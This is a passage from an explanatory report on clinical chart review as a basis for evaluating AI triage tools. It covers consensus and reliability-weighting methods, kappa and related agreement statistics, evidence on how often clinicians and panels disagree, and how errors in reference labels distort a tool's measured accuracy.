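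These image studies are only a rough guide to chart review. Every reader of an X-ray has the whole image on the screen, while a chart reviewer can miss an entire document, so discussion may correct more oversights in charts than in images. But the retinopathy scale has written definitions that specialists have used for years, and most questions about who needs a particular service have no such definitions.

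### Weighting reviewers by reliability

A vote counts every reviewer equally, even if one misses far more cases than the others. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a statistical method that estimates each reviewer's reliability and weights the answers accordingly. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to scoring AI systems.

Both methods give each reviewer an error table, which lists how often the reviewer gives each answer when the true answer is yes and when it is no. Suppose that 20% of the patients in Mrs Hale's study truly had a flare-up, and that the tables look like this:

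| | Says yes when the truth is yes | Says yes when the truth is no |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A** | 95% | 2% |
| **Reviewer B** | 70% | 5% |
| **Reviewer C** | 60% | 5% |

A said yes, and B and C said no. The probability that a patient had a flare-up and received those three answers is 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.0228. The probability that a patient had no flare-up and received them is 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0144. The chance that Mrs Hale had a flare-up is therefore 0.0228 ÷ (0.0228 + 0.0144), or about 61%. A's yes outweighs the two noes because A almost never says yes when there was no flare-up, while B and C often say no when there was one.

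Dawid and Skene's method would turn the 61% into a "yes". STABLEVAL keeps the number and uses it to award partial credit. Its reviewers grade the answers of AI systems, but the same idea also applies to triage labels. A tool that answers "yes" for Mrs Hale would get 0.61 of a point, and one that answers "no" would get 0.39.

Nobody knows the error tables in advance, so the program estimates them from the answers. It first treats the majority vote on each chart as the truth and tallies each reviewer's answers against it. From these tallies it calculates a probability for every chart, as above. It then tallies the answers again, using the probabilities in place of the majority vote, and repeats these two steps until the figures stop changing.

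A reviewer's estimated reliability measures how well they agree with the other reviewers. If B and C both followed a mistaken rule on most charts and A followed the right one, the program would wrongly estimate that A gives too many false yeses. The multiplication also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. The program needs many charts per reviewer, so it can estimate very little about a third expert who sees only a few split cases.

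Bonagiri and colleagues tested STABLEVAL on simulated data and on four sets of human judgements, including 6,712 from a comparison of chatbot answers and a smaller set about summaries of medical research. None of the data came from patient records. As reviewers became more varied or careless, rankings of AI systems based on majority votes became less stable, while rankings based on STABLEVAL changed less. Their mathematical argument against voting is that dropping one reviewer can flip a close vote, but this changes the ranking of two tools only if their scores are already close. STABLEVAL's guarantee of stability assumes that its statistical model is correct and that the number of labelled items grows without limit.

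### What each procedure costs

The table below estimates reviewer time for 100 charts and one yes-or-no question. It assumes that a reviewer takes 30 minutes to read a chart, that three reviewers split on 24 charts, and that each reviewer needs ten more minutes to reconsider a split chart. Any two of the three would disagree on about 16 of those 24 charts.

| Procedure | Reviewer hours | Answers on file | Wrong labels that tend to survive |
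|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous review | 150, all in meetings | One joint answer | Those the group talks itself into |
| Independent review, then discussion | 162, of which 12 in meetings | Three per chart, plus the final answer | Those all three gave at the start, or one reviewer argued for successfully |
| Majority vote | 150 | Three per chart | Those two reviewers share |
| Two reviewers, third for split charts | 108 | Two per chart, three if split | Those the first two share, and the third reviewer's own errors |
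| Written rounds | 162, no meetings | Three per chart, plus every change | The same as for discussion |
| Statistical weighting | 150, plus the analysis | Three per chart, plus estimated reliability | Those most reviewers make consistently |

The third-reviewer design takes about a third less time than discussion. A team with a fixed budget could use the savings to review nearly 50 more charts.

### Where the cases went in three studies

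Three 2026 studies of patient records used different combinations of these steps:

| | Emergency triage, France | Myeloma, Germany | Gum disease, Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 657 visits | 500 questions about 100 patients | 105 patients |
| Independent reviewers per case | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Agreed at once | 502 (76.4%) | 326 (65.2%) | 93 (88.6%) |
| Settled by the reviewers' discussion | 155 (23.6%) | none | 5 (4.8%) |
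| Settled by a further expert | none | 143 (28.6%) | 7 (6.7%) |
| Dropped | none | 31 (6.2%) | none |

The percentages do not show which group of clinicians agreed best, because the tasks differed and three reviewers are less likely to be unanimous than two.

In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026) had three senior emergency physicians in Lille assign levels on the French triage scale. The physicians saw the transcript of the nurse's interview, the vital signs and basic details such as age, but not the nurse's rating or anything that happened later. They discussed the 155 split cases and then took a majority vote. The study's "consensus" labels may therefore include some that one physician still opposed.

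Some of the published figures contradict one another. The numbers of patients at each level in the consensus labels (4, 86, 354, 118 and 95) are identical to those in the nurses' original ratings, yet the two sets of ratings reportedly matched in only 30.3% of cases, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. The consensus was also reportedly more than one level away from the nurse's rating in 47 cases, but according to the results only 49.8% of the nurses' ratings were within one level, which implies about 330 such cases. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the scores calculated from the labels are hard to trust, including the 90.0% exact match published in March 2026 for the best model, URGENTIAPARSE.

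In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had four oncologists answer questions from the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Two of the four answered each question, for example whether a patient was currently taking a certain drug, and could abstain if the record gave no clear answer. When the two differed, a senior haematologist compared their answers, comments and chosen evidence side by side and settled the answer, with the option of rejecting both.

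The haematologist also sorted the 143 adjudicated cases by type. In 56, the two answers meant the same thing in different words, and in another 52 the difference would not have affected a clinical decision. Only 12 involved different conclusions about how to manage the patient. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the answer form, and a stricter form might have saved the haematologist some work.

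Moll and colleagues dropped 31 questions, and both oncologists had abstained on 29 of them. Dropping these is reasonable when there is no answer to score against, but it also removes any test of how the AI system handles questions that the record can't settle, which will come up when a triage tool is in daily use.

The haematologist who drafted the questions also ruled alone on the reviewers' disagreements. The haematologist later examined 115 answers where the AI system differed from the labels, and judged that the system was right and the label wrong in 11. Nobody rechecked the labels that the system matched, so some of those may also be wrong.

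In Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu (2026), *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two periodontologists (gum specialists) classified each patient from the full chart and X-ray. They disagreed on 12 patients and settled 5 of these by discussion. A third, more experienced specialist decided the other 7, the most difficult cases, but had less information than the first two. For data-protection reasons, this specialist could see only the written summaries given to the AI models. All three models agreed with the third specialist on all 7, perhaps partly because they had read the same text. Leaving out these 7 patients made little difference to the models' scores.

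In tests run in July 2026, the choice of label changed the models' scores but not their order. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the final labels in full for 99.0% of patients, but matched each periodontologist's own first answers for only 92–94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's match rate fell from 95.2% to 90–91%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 85.7% to 80–81%.

### Would another panel give the same label?

When a panel discusses a case until its members agree, the label can look certain, but a different panel might have chosen another label. The only way to find out how often panels would differ is to have two panels label the same cases, and each of the three studies in the table above used only one panel.

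For eye photographs, the remote panels of Ali and colleagues agreed closely with the in-person panel, which is reassuring. But their weighted kappa penalizes small differences only lightly. On a five-step scale, a one-step disagreement counts a sixteenth as much as a four-step one, so kappa can be 0.95 even when a fair number of images are graded one step apart.

For patient records the evidence is much worse. In the most direct test, 13 physicians working in pairs reviewed the records of 95 hospital patients who had suffered serious problems such as kidney failure or dangerously low potassium. They rated how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care had been, first separately and then after discussing their differences with their partner. This is how reliable the ratings were, where 1 means perfect agreement:

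| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Did care cause the problem?** | | |
| Reviewers in the same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Reviewers in different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| **How good was the care?** | | |
| Reviewers in the same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Reviewers in different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion greatly increased agreement between partners but barely changed agreement between pairs. A study with a single pair would have reported a reliability of 0.71 and could not have shown that another pair would often have disagreed. Even before discussing a record, partners agreed more than reviewers from different pairs did, probably because they had picked up each other's habits on earlier records. Reviewers' first answers may therefore be less independent than they look once a panel has worked together for a while, which would also undermine the assumption of independence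 behind statistical weighting.

Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2008), in *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessment of adverse events does not improve*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Two physicians independently reviewed each of 4,272 records from 21 Dutch hospitals for harm caused by care, then discussed the cases on which they differed. Discussion made the physicians in each pair more consistent with each other but did not make different pairs more consistent.

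Whole teams can differ even more. In Belgium, two independent teams reviewed 1,515 records from eight hospitals, looking for five complications such as pressure ulcers and infections after surgery. One team rated care as a highly probable cause of 95.5% of the adverse events, and the other did so for 38.9%.

These studies dealt with harm and blame, and physicians may hold stronger personal standards on those than on whether a patient had a recent asthma attack. Agreement on triage labels could be higher, especially where the protocol asks narrow factual questions. Agreement among panels that judge treatments from written scenarios, with no chart to search, seems to fall somewhere in between. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, had three separate nine-member panels judge the same two procedures, hysterectomy and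 operations to restore blood flow to the heart. When another team compared a panel that met in person with one that worked only by post, the kappas for identifying overuse were 0.70 for hysterectomy and 0.57 for the heart procedures, which the team considered similar to the method's usual reproducibility. The panels disagreed completely on only 3 of 636 hysterectomy cases, which one rated appropriate and the other inappropriate.

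A team that cannot have a second panel review every chart can give it a random sample. The sample should include charts on which the first panel agreed at once, because shared mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed there. If two panels of three each label 50 charts and give the same answer on 45, they agree on 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 96%. At 30 minutes per chart per reviewer, the second panel would need 75 reviewer hours plus time for discussion.

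## How much do clinicians disagree, and why?

An agreement rate means little without some idea of how easy the cases were to agree on. If 45 of 50 patients plainly did not need the service, two panels could agree on 90% of the charts while disagreeing about every patient who might have needed it.

### Percent agreement and kappa

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases that two reviewers label the same way. Some of this agreement happens by chance. Two reviewers who each answered "no" at random on 80% of charts, and "yes" on the rest, would still agree on 68% of them on average, because both would say no on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both would say yes on 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

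*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for that luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, written as a fraction, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from how often each reviewer used each answer. The first bracket is the agreement the reviewers achieved beyond chance, and the second is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

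Suppose reviewers A and B read the charts of 200 surgical patients and decide whether a hospitalist should co-manage each one. Most of these patients are fairly healthy:

| Hospital 1 | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says yes** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A says no** | 20 | 150 | 170 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 170 of 200 charts, or 85%. A says yes to 15% of patients and B to 20%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.71. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48.

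At another hospital, half the patients have complicated histories:

| Hospital 2 | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A says yes** | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| **A says no** | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The reviewers again agree on 170 charts. Each says yes for half the patients, so chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

The lower kappa for Hospital 1 also reflects a real problem, although statisticians often call this effect the kappa paradox and treat it as a defect of the measure. In Hospital 1, B would confirm only 20 of A's 30 choices, and A would confirm only 20 of B's 40. In Hospital 2, each would confirm 85% of the other's choices. Percent agreement hides this difference because the 150 easy patients in Hospital 1 outnumber the difficult ones.

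Kappa can fall to zero while agreement stays high. If A had said no to all 200 patients and B had said yes to 30, they would agree on 85% and kappa would be exactly 0. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians scored how reasonable they found the tags that GPT-5.2 had attached to 80 health questions. They gave identical scores 83–87% of the time, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18 because they approved of nearly every tag.

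Moll and colleagues saw the same effect when they applied their myeloma questions to MIMIC-IV, a public database of US hospital records. On simple questions that a single document could answer, two oncologists agreed on 75.0% of 40 answers, with a kappa of 0.34. Most of the answers (72.5%) were "False", which made chance agreement likely. For a set of questions about the Munich records, raw agreement was almost the same (74.6%), but kappa was 0.60.

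The hardest Munich questions show the opposite effect. They required oncologists to apply several criteria to evidence from different documents, and the oncologists agreed on only 61.4% of them. Kappa was still 0.57, compared with 0.34 for the simple MIMIC-IV questions, because the hard questions had many possible answers and two people would rarely pick the same one by chance. Comparing only the kappas would wrongly suggest that the oncologists agreed more often on the hard questions. The 0.34 is also very imprecise because it is based on only 40 answers, with a rough 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.7.

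Some researchers also report the *prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa* (PABAK), which ignores how common each answer is. For a yes-or-no question, it sets chance agreement at one half, so PABAK equals 2Pₒ − 1, or 0.70 in both hospitals above. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (July 2026), ten physicians judged whether AI models had answered clinical questions correctly. On average, pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61 and a PABAK of 0.68. The gap between agreement and kappa was largest for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, which answered correctly only 13.6% and 16.6% of the time.

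PABAK is percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information. The four counts in the table are more useful because a reader can calculate all three measures from them.

### Ordered levels and larger panels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, even when one reviewer says "routine" and the other says "emergency". *Weighted kappa*, which Ali and colleagues used for eye photographs, penalises larger differences more heavily:

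κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

Here are two reviewers' ratings of 100 patient messages:

| | B: routine | B: soon | B: emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: routine** | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| **A: soon** | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| **A: emergency** | 0 | 5 | 15 |

The reviewers agree on 70 messages and are one level apart on the other 30. Chance agreement is 0.38, so ordinary kappa is 0.52. Quadratic weighting, the most common kind, squares the distance between ratings. On this scale, the penalty is 0.25 for a one-level difference and 1 for a two-level difference, so the average observed penalty is 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. By chance, the reviewers would be one level apart on 42% of messages and two levels apart on 20%, an average penalty of 0.305. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.075 ÷ 0.305, or 0.75. Linear weighting, in which the penalty rises in equal steps, gives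 0.63.

The same ratings give a kappa of 0.52, 0.63 or 0.75 depending on the weights, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers name the weights they used. The usual weights also treat all steps on the scale as equally important. Confusing "soon" with "emergency" counts as much as confusing "routine" with "soon", although most clinicians would worry much more about the error involving an emergency.

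*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more reviewers. It compares the average agreement among all pairs of reviewers with the agreement expected by chance, given how often the whole group used each label. Different people can review different cases. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of reviewers, with missing ratings, and with labels that are categories, ordered levels or numbers. When all reviewers rate every case and the labels have no order, Fleiss' kappa and alpha are usually almost equal.

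### How often clinicians agree about urgency

Emergency staff who use an established scale agree fairly well. In *Inter-rater agreement of the triagesystem RETTS-HEV* (Nissen, Kirkegaard and colleagues, 2013), two nurses at a Danish hospital assessed the same 146 patients at the same time, without knowing each other's ratings. Fleiss' kappa on the five-level scale was 0.60, although the nurses had no training before the study. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* reports a weighted kappa of 0.701 between a nurse and a physician. It also cites a 1998 Boston study in which nurses and a researcher chose the same level for 77% of patients and were one level apart for another 22%. In the studies that *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?* covers, weighted kappas range from 0.671 to 0.840.

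Clinicians agree less when they judge urgency from a record, as reviewers of AI tools usually must. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested Sentinel in *From Days to Minutes*. Sentinel is an AI agent that triages the blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight readings patients take at home. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners created the reference labels by rating 500 readings from 340 patients. Each reading went to three of the six, who each chose one of four levels: emergency (contact the patient within an hour), urgent (within a day), monitor (review within two weeks) or not an issue. They could see 30 days of trends, the patient's diagnoses and hospital stays, and a year of clinical notes, but not one another's ratings or Sentinel's. All six work with AnsibleHealth, the company that built Sentinel, and co-wrote the study.

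In the March 2026 results, two clinicians rating the same reading agreed 59.7% of the time on average, with individual pairs ranging from 46.2% to 69.1%. All three reviewers agreed on 42.8% of readings, and on 6.6% they chose three different levels. On the remaining 50.6%, two agreed and one did not, so one of the three pairs matched. Average pairwise agreement is therefore 42.8% plus a third of 50.6%, or 59.7%. A study that reports pairwise agreement will show a higher figure than one that reports unanimous agreement, even if its reviewers are no more consistent.

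Kim and colleagues do not report a kappa for the clinicians. About half of the majority labels were "not an issue", and the mix of all four levels implies chance agreement of around 37%, so kappa was probably about 0.36. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked 50 clinicians to sort written psychiatric cases into four levels, with 5 to 8 clinicians rating each case. Pairs of clinicians agreed 63.1% of the time, only slightly more than in the Sentinel study, but Fleiss' kappa was higher, at 0.50, because the researchers had written equal numbers of cases for each level, which lowered chance agreement to about 25%.

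The Sentinel reviewers also disagreed with themselves. Each rated 20 of their own readings five times, and their answers matched on between 11 (55%) and 19 (95%) of the 20, with an average of 75.8%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 34% to 74% for the least consistent reviewer and 76% to 99% for the most consistent. Kim and colleagues do not specify whether a match required all five answers to be the same, which would be a harder test than repeating an answer once. Still, if clinicians often change their own answers, some of the disagreement between them can't come from settled differences of opinion.

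Yes-or-no questions produce higher raw agreement. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged whether each patient could manage at home, whether the patient needed an in-person visit, and whether the patient needed a test or referral. Individual physicians matched the majority answer 90.5% of the time. If each physician's own vote counted toward the majority, that figure overstates how often the physicians agreed with each other. The three would have split on about 28% of questions, and pairs of physicians would have agreed about 81% of the time on average. Much of that agreement would also have occurred by chance, because each question had only two possible answers.

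In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026), eight physicians sorted 30 invented patients into three levels of risk under European guidelines. Their agreement with the consensus labels of three senior cardiologists ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.15 to 0.93, with a pooled value of 0.52. Agreement among the eight was 0.44 on Gwet's AC2, a coefficient less sensitive than kappa to uneven category sizes. A study with only one of these physicians as its human comparison could have made doctors look very poor or very good at this task, depending on which one it recruited.

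Two critical care clinicians rated the quality of two triage tools' output in 40 cases, using a scorecard that Heerschap and colleagues published in November 2026. They scored 13 qualities, such as clarity and the appropriateness of the advice, from 1 to 6. For the tool in which a statistical model sets the urgency level, they gave the same score 48.7% of the time and came within one point of each other 88.8% of the time. For the tool that relied on GPT-5.2 throughout, the figures were 67.9% and 98.5%.

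The clinicians, cases and scorecard were the same, so the difference must come from the outputs. The GPT-5.2 tool's scores averaged 5.75 out of 6, which left little room to disagree, while the other tool's averaged 4.63. Agreement within one point is also an easy test to pass on a six-point scale, since two people scoring at random would pass it 44% of the time.

### Five causes

Mrs Hale's case can show how the causes of disagreement differ, and why they need different remedies:

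| Cause | How it could divide her reviewers | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked fact | C never opens the urgent care note | Showing C the note |
| Unclear rule | A relies on the recent note, B on the specialist's old letter | A line in the manual |
| Missing information | Nobody recorded whether the steroid tablets helped | A call to the patient or the clinic |
| Different tolerance of risk | A and B both put her chance of breathing trouble at 5%, but only A thinks that justifies a hospitalist's time | An agreed threshold |
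| Real clinical uncertainty | Lung specialists with all the facts still differ on whether one wheezy episode was asthma | Perhaps nothing |

Reviewers are most likely to overlook facts when they work fast. The median time Sentinel reviewers spent on a reading ranged from 7 seconds for one physician to 28 seconds for one nurse practitioner. The majority rated one reading, a weight of 72.05 kg from an 87-year-old woman, "not an issue". She had left hospital the day before and was 3 to 6 kg above her usual weight, a possible sign of fluid retention. Of two physicians who later reviewed the case with the AI agent's explanation, one called it urgent and the other an emergency. The first reviewers may have seen the weight gain and thought it unimportant, but at that speed they could easily have missed it.

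Rules are often unclear at the borders between categories. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), annotators wrote guidelines for sorting patient messages. Many of their disagreements were over whether to choose self-care or a scheduled visit, or a scheduled visit or urgent clinician review. Better definitions can move or sharpen a border, but some messages will always fall close to it.

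Clinicians can disagree even when the rule is clear. The European guidelines that Ferreira Santos and colleagues used give a formula and exact cut-offs for most patients. The researchers used a spreadsheet to apply the formula to risk factors that eleven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had extracted from the cases. In the May 2026 results, every model's weighted kappa against the cardiologists' labels rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 in the 20 cases to which the formula applied, so finding the right category was largely a matter of calculation. The eight physicians probably differed partly in how accurately they applied the rule, and a more detailed manual would not help someone who estimates the result by eye.

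Missing information is a particular problem in patients' own messages, which often leave out how symptoms have changed, how severe they are, or which other illnesses the patient has. Reviewers have to fill these gaps with assumptions, so two reviewers can disagree about the same message because they assumed different things about the patient.

The Sentinel ratings suggest that clinicians also differ widely in how much risk they tolerate. The number of readings each clinician rated as emergencies ranged from 2 of 250 (0.8%) to 40 of 250 (16.0%). Each clinician saw a different half of the 500 readings, but that could not plausibly explain a twentyfold difference. All six had the same written definitions and tie-breaking rules, including advice to choose "emergency" if an immediate risk was uncertain but possible. Almost any abnormal reading from an elderly patient with heart failure could meet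 that test.

One nurse practitioner's ratings fit this explanation especially well. Of the 21 readings that two colleagues had both rated urgent or both rated emergencies, this reviewer put 20 in one of those two levels. But the reviewer gave the emergency label to only 1 of the 8 that both colleagues had rated emergencies. The numbers are small, but the reviewer seems to have recognized the same sick patients and reserved the top category for more extreme cases.

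Real clinical uncertainty is harder to isolate. Weilnhammer and colleagues come close because they designed each of their 112 psychiatric cases to contain enough detail to support one urgency level. GPT-5.4 drafted and checked the cases, and a psychiatrist approved them. At least three-quarters of the clinicians chose the same level for 62 cases. On another 48, nearly all the ratings fell on two neighbouring levels, and ratings spread more widely on only 2. Missing facts probably explain little of this disagreement. But a clinician who rates a suicidal patient "within 24 to 48 hours" while a colleague says "immediately" may worry less about delay, read the definitions differently, or be unsure what will happen. To tell these apart, a study would need to ask clinicians for their reasons or their estimates of risk.

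### The HealthBench analysis

The largest analysis of why physicians disagree comes from a related task, judging chatbot answers to health questions. In one part of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of such answers, physicians judged whether an answer met a written criterion in areas such as emergency referrals, asking for more context, and expressing uncertainty. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, where each case is one answer paired with one criterion.

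Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the "met" or "not met" judgements among its sources. The physician accounted for 2.4%, because some physicians were stricter than others on average. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because answers met some criteria more often than others. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

The 81.8% figure describes variation in the labels, so it does not mean that 81.8% of disagreement comes from the case. Labels would vary even if physicians agreed on every case, because some chatbot answers are good and others are bad. The statistical model had no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% includes this ordinary variation as well as real disagreement.

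The published figures allow a rough estimate of the two parts. When two physicians rate each case, the variance within cases is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11. That is about 60% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the physicians' 2.4% leaves close to 60 of the 81.8 points as disagreement about particular cases. The other 20 or so points reflect differences between cases that both physicians recognised.

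The 2.4% measures only whether a physician is lenient or strict overall. A physician who is strict about emergencies and lenient about vague wording could score as average, and the effect of those habits would appear in the case-specific part. The figure also comes from a yes-or-no judgement against a written criterion, so it does not contradict the large differences among the Sentinel reviewers, who had to decide for themselves what counted as an emergency.

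The more useful finding concerns missing information. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty the patient's question contained:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement, meaning how often clinicians disagreed relative to how often they agreed, were 28.0 to 72.0 for questions with missing context or ambiguous wording and 13.2 to 86.8 for questions with no uncertainty, a ratio of 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). For questions with real medical ambiguity, the ratio was 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25). The data show no effect of medical ambiguity, though a modest one is still possible.

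This supports giving reviewers fuller information before trying to improve their judgement, but it leaves most disagreement unexplained. The kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas also tested medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and the length of the answers, but none of these predicted well which cases physicians would disagree on. Predictions from the full text of each case were no better than chance.

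The result on ambiguity may not apply directly to triage. HealthBench physicians judged a chatbot's answer, and they can easily agree that an answer admits uncertainty even if they would treat the patient differently. A triage reviewer, however, has to choose an urgency level. The comparison was also observational, so questions with missing context may have differed in other ways that made their answers harder to grade.

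The data also include only two physicians' judgements for 94.1% of cases, so when the two disagreed, there was no way to tell whether either view was unusual. No physician judged the same case twice, so the analysis can't separate lasting differences of opinion between physicians from inconsistency in each physician's own judgements. That inconsistency may be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

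### What "substantial agreement" justifies

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, usually with a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. It calls agreement slight for values from 0 to 0.2, fair up to 0.4, moderate up to 0.6, substantial up to 0.8, and almost perfect above that. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch themselves called these divisions arbitrary. They did not base them on evidence about how much agreement is enough for a clinical decision.

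On this scale, agreement was moderate in Hospital 1 and substantial in Hospital 2, although both pairs of reviewers agreed on 85% of charts. Sampling error also makes the category uncertain. Even with 200 charts, a rough 95% confidence interval for Hospital 1's kappa of 0.48 runs from 0.31 to 0.65, which covers "fair", "moderate" and "substantial".

With fewer charts, it may be better not to calculate kappa. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan* had only 36 ratings to compare, most of them likely to fall in a few categories. It reported its consensus procedure instead, on the grounds that a kappa would be more likely to mislead than to inform.

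When reviewers reach a kappa of 0.7, we can conclude that they agreed well beyond chance on this mix of patients and that they shared some basis for their decisions, whether a rule, training or clinical sense. That shared basis could still be wrong, and another panel might not have agreed with them.

A high kappa for a whole scale does not show that reviewers agree about the most urgent patients. Kim and colleagues describe Sentinel's agreement with itself across five runs as almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 in March 2026 using Claude Opus 4.6. For the emergency category alone, which made up 3.6% of its ratings, the confidence interval for kappa ran from 0.37 to 1.00. A tool that gave each patient the same wrong rating in every run would score 1 on such a test.

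Some teams set thresholds for both raw agreement and kappa. *Quality of care assessment in geriatric evaluation and management units*, which describes a chart-review tool, required more than 70% raw agreement and a kappa above 0.40. The oncologists' simple MIMIC-IV answers would pass the first threshold, with 75.0% raw agreement, but fail the second, with a kappa of 0.34. Using both thresholds is a sensible way to find questions that need attention, but a failure does not show whether the rule is unclear or positive cases are just rare. To find out, the team has to go back to the disputed charts and ask the reviewers why they disagreed.

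## How does reviewer disagreement change a tool's measured accuracy?

If two reviewers label the same patient differently and only one answer can be right, at least one of them has made a mistake. Some of these mistakes end up in the reference labels, where they cause the tool's right answers to be marked wrong or its wrong answers to be marked right. Whether measured accuracy falls or rises overall depends mostly on whether the tool makes mistakes on the same patients as the reviewers. The arithmetic below assumes that every case has one right answer. Where a case has several, a scoring method that keeps the reviewers' differing labels may be a better choice.

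### Separate mistakes

Suppose an AI tool picks out surgical patients for co-management, and 200 of 1,000 patients truly need it. The tool has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The reviewers correctly identify 90% of the patients who need co-management and 95% of those who don't. Suppose also that the mistakes are *independent*, meaning that the tool is no more likely to be wrong about a patient whom the reviewers got wrong.

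| | Patients | Tool flags | Tool doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needs it, label says yes** | 180 | 171 | 9 |
| **Doesn't need it, label says yes** | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| **Needs it, label says no** | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| **Doesn't need it, label says no** | 760 | 38 | 722 |

Researchers running the study see only the labels. Of the 220 patients labeled positive, the tool flagged 173, so they report a sensitivity of 78.6%. Of the 780 labeled negative, it left 723 unflagged, so they report a specificity of 92.7%. For 38 of the 47 patients the tool appears to miss, the label was wrong and the tool was right. A perfect tool would have a measured sensitivity of 81.8% against these labels, because only 180 of the 220 positive labels are correct.

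The general formulas add up the same four groups. If *p* is the share of patients who are truly positive, Se and Sp are the tool's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_L and Sp_L are those of the labels, then:

measured sensitivity = [p × Se × Se_L + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_L)] ÷ [p × Se_L + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_L)]

measured specificity = [(1 − p) × Sp × Sp_L + p(1 − Se)(1 − Se_L)] ÷ [(1 − p) × Sp_L + p(1 − Se_L)]

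Because *p* appears in both, the same tool and the same reviewers produce different scores in different groups of patients:

| Truly positive | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.8% | 94.5% |
| 20% | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 90.3% | 86.4% |

If 5% of patients need the service, and reviewers correctly label 90% of those who need it and 95% of those who don't, then among 1,000 patients they will on average label 45 positive correctly and 47.5 positive by mistake. More than half of the patients labeled positive don't need the service, and a tool that correctly leaves them unflagged is scored as having missed them. A triage study in which few patients need the service therefore needs reviewers who rarely label a patient positive by mistake.

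Researchers can calculate the tool's true sensitivity from the measured results if they know how often the reviewers wrongly say yes. In the first example that rate is 5%, which is equivalent to the reviewers saying yes to a random 5% of all patients and to some of the remaining patients who are truly positive. The random 5% accounts for 11.5 of the 173 yes labels among the 230 patients the tool flagged, and for 50 of the 220 yes labels among all 1,000 patients. Subtracting these gives a true sensitivity of (173 − 11.5) ÷ (220 − 50), or 95%.

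The corrected sensitivity depends on the assumed rate, though. The same data would give a sensitivity of 87% at a rate of 3%, and 81% at 1%. Few studies of triage tools can distinguish between those rates. The correction also fails if the tool and the reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same patients.

### Shared mistakes

A tool and its reviewers often read the same record, so a gap or misleading phrase in it can lead both to the same mistake. If Mrs Hale's reviewers and the tool all overlook the urgent care note, the label and the tool's answer are both "no", and the study counts the answer as correct.

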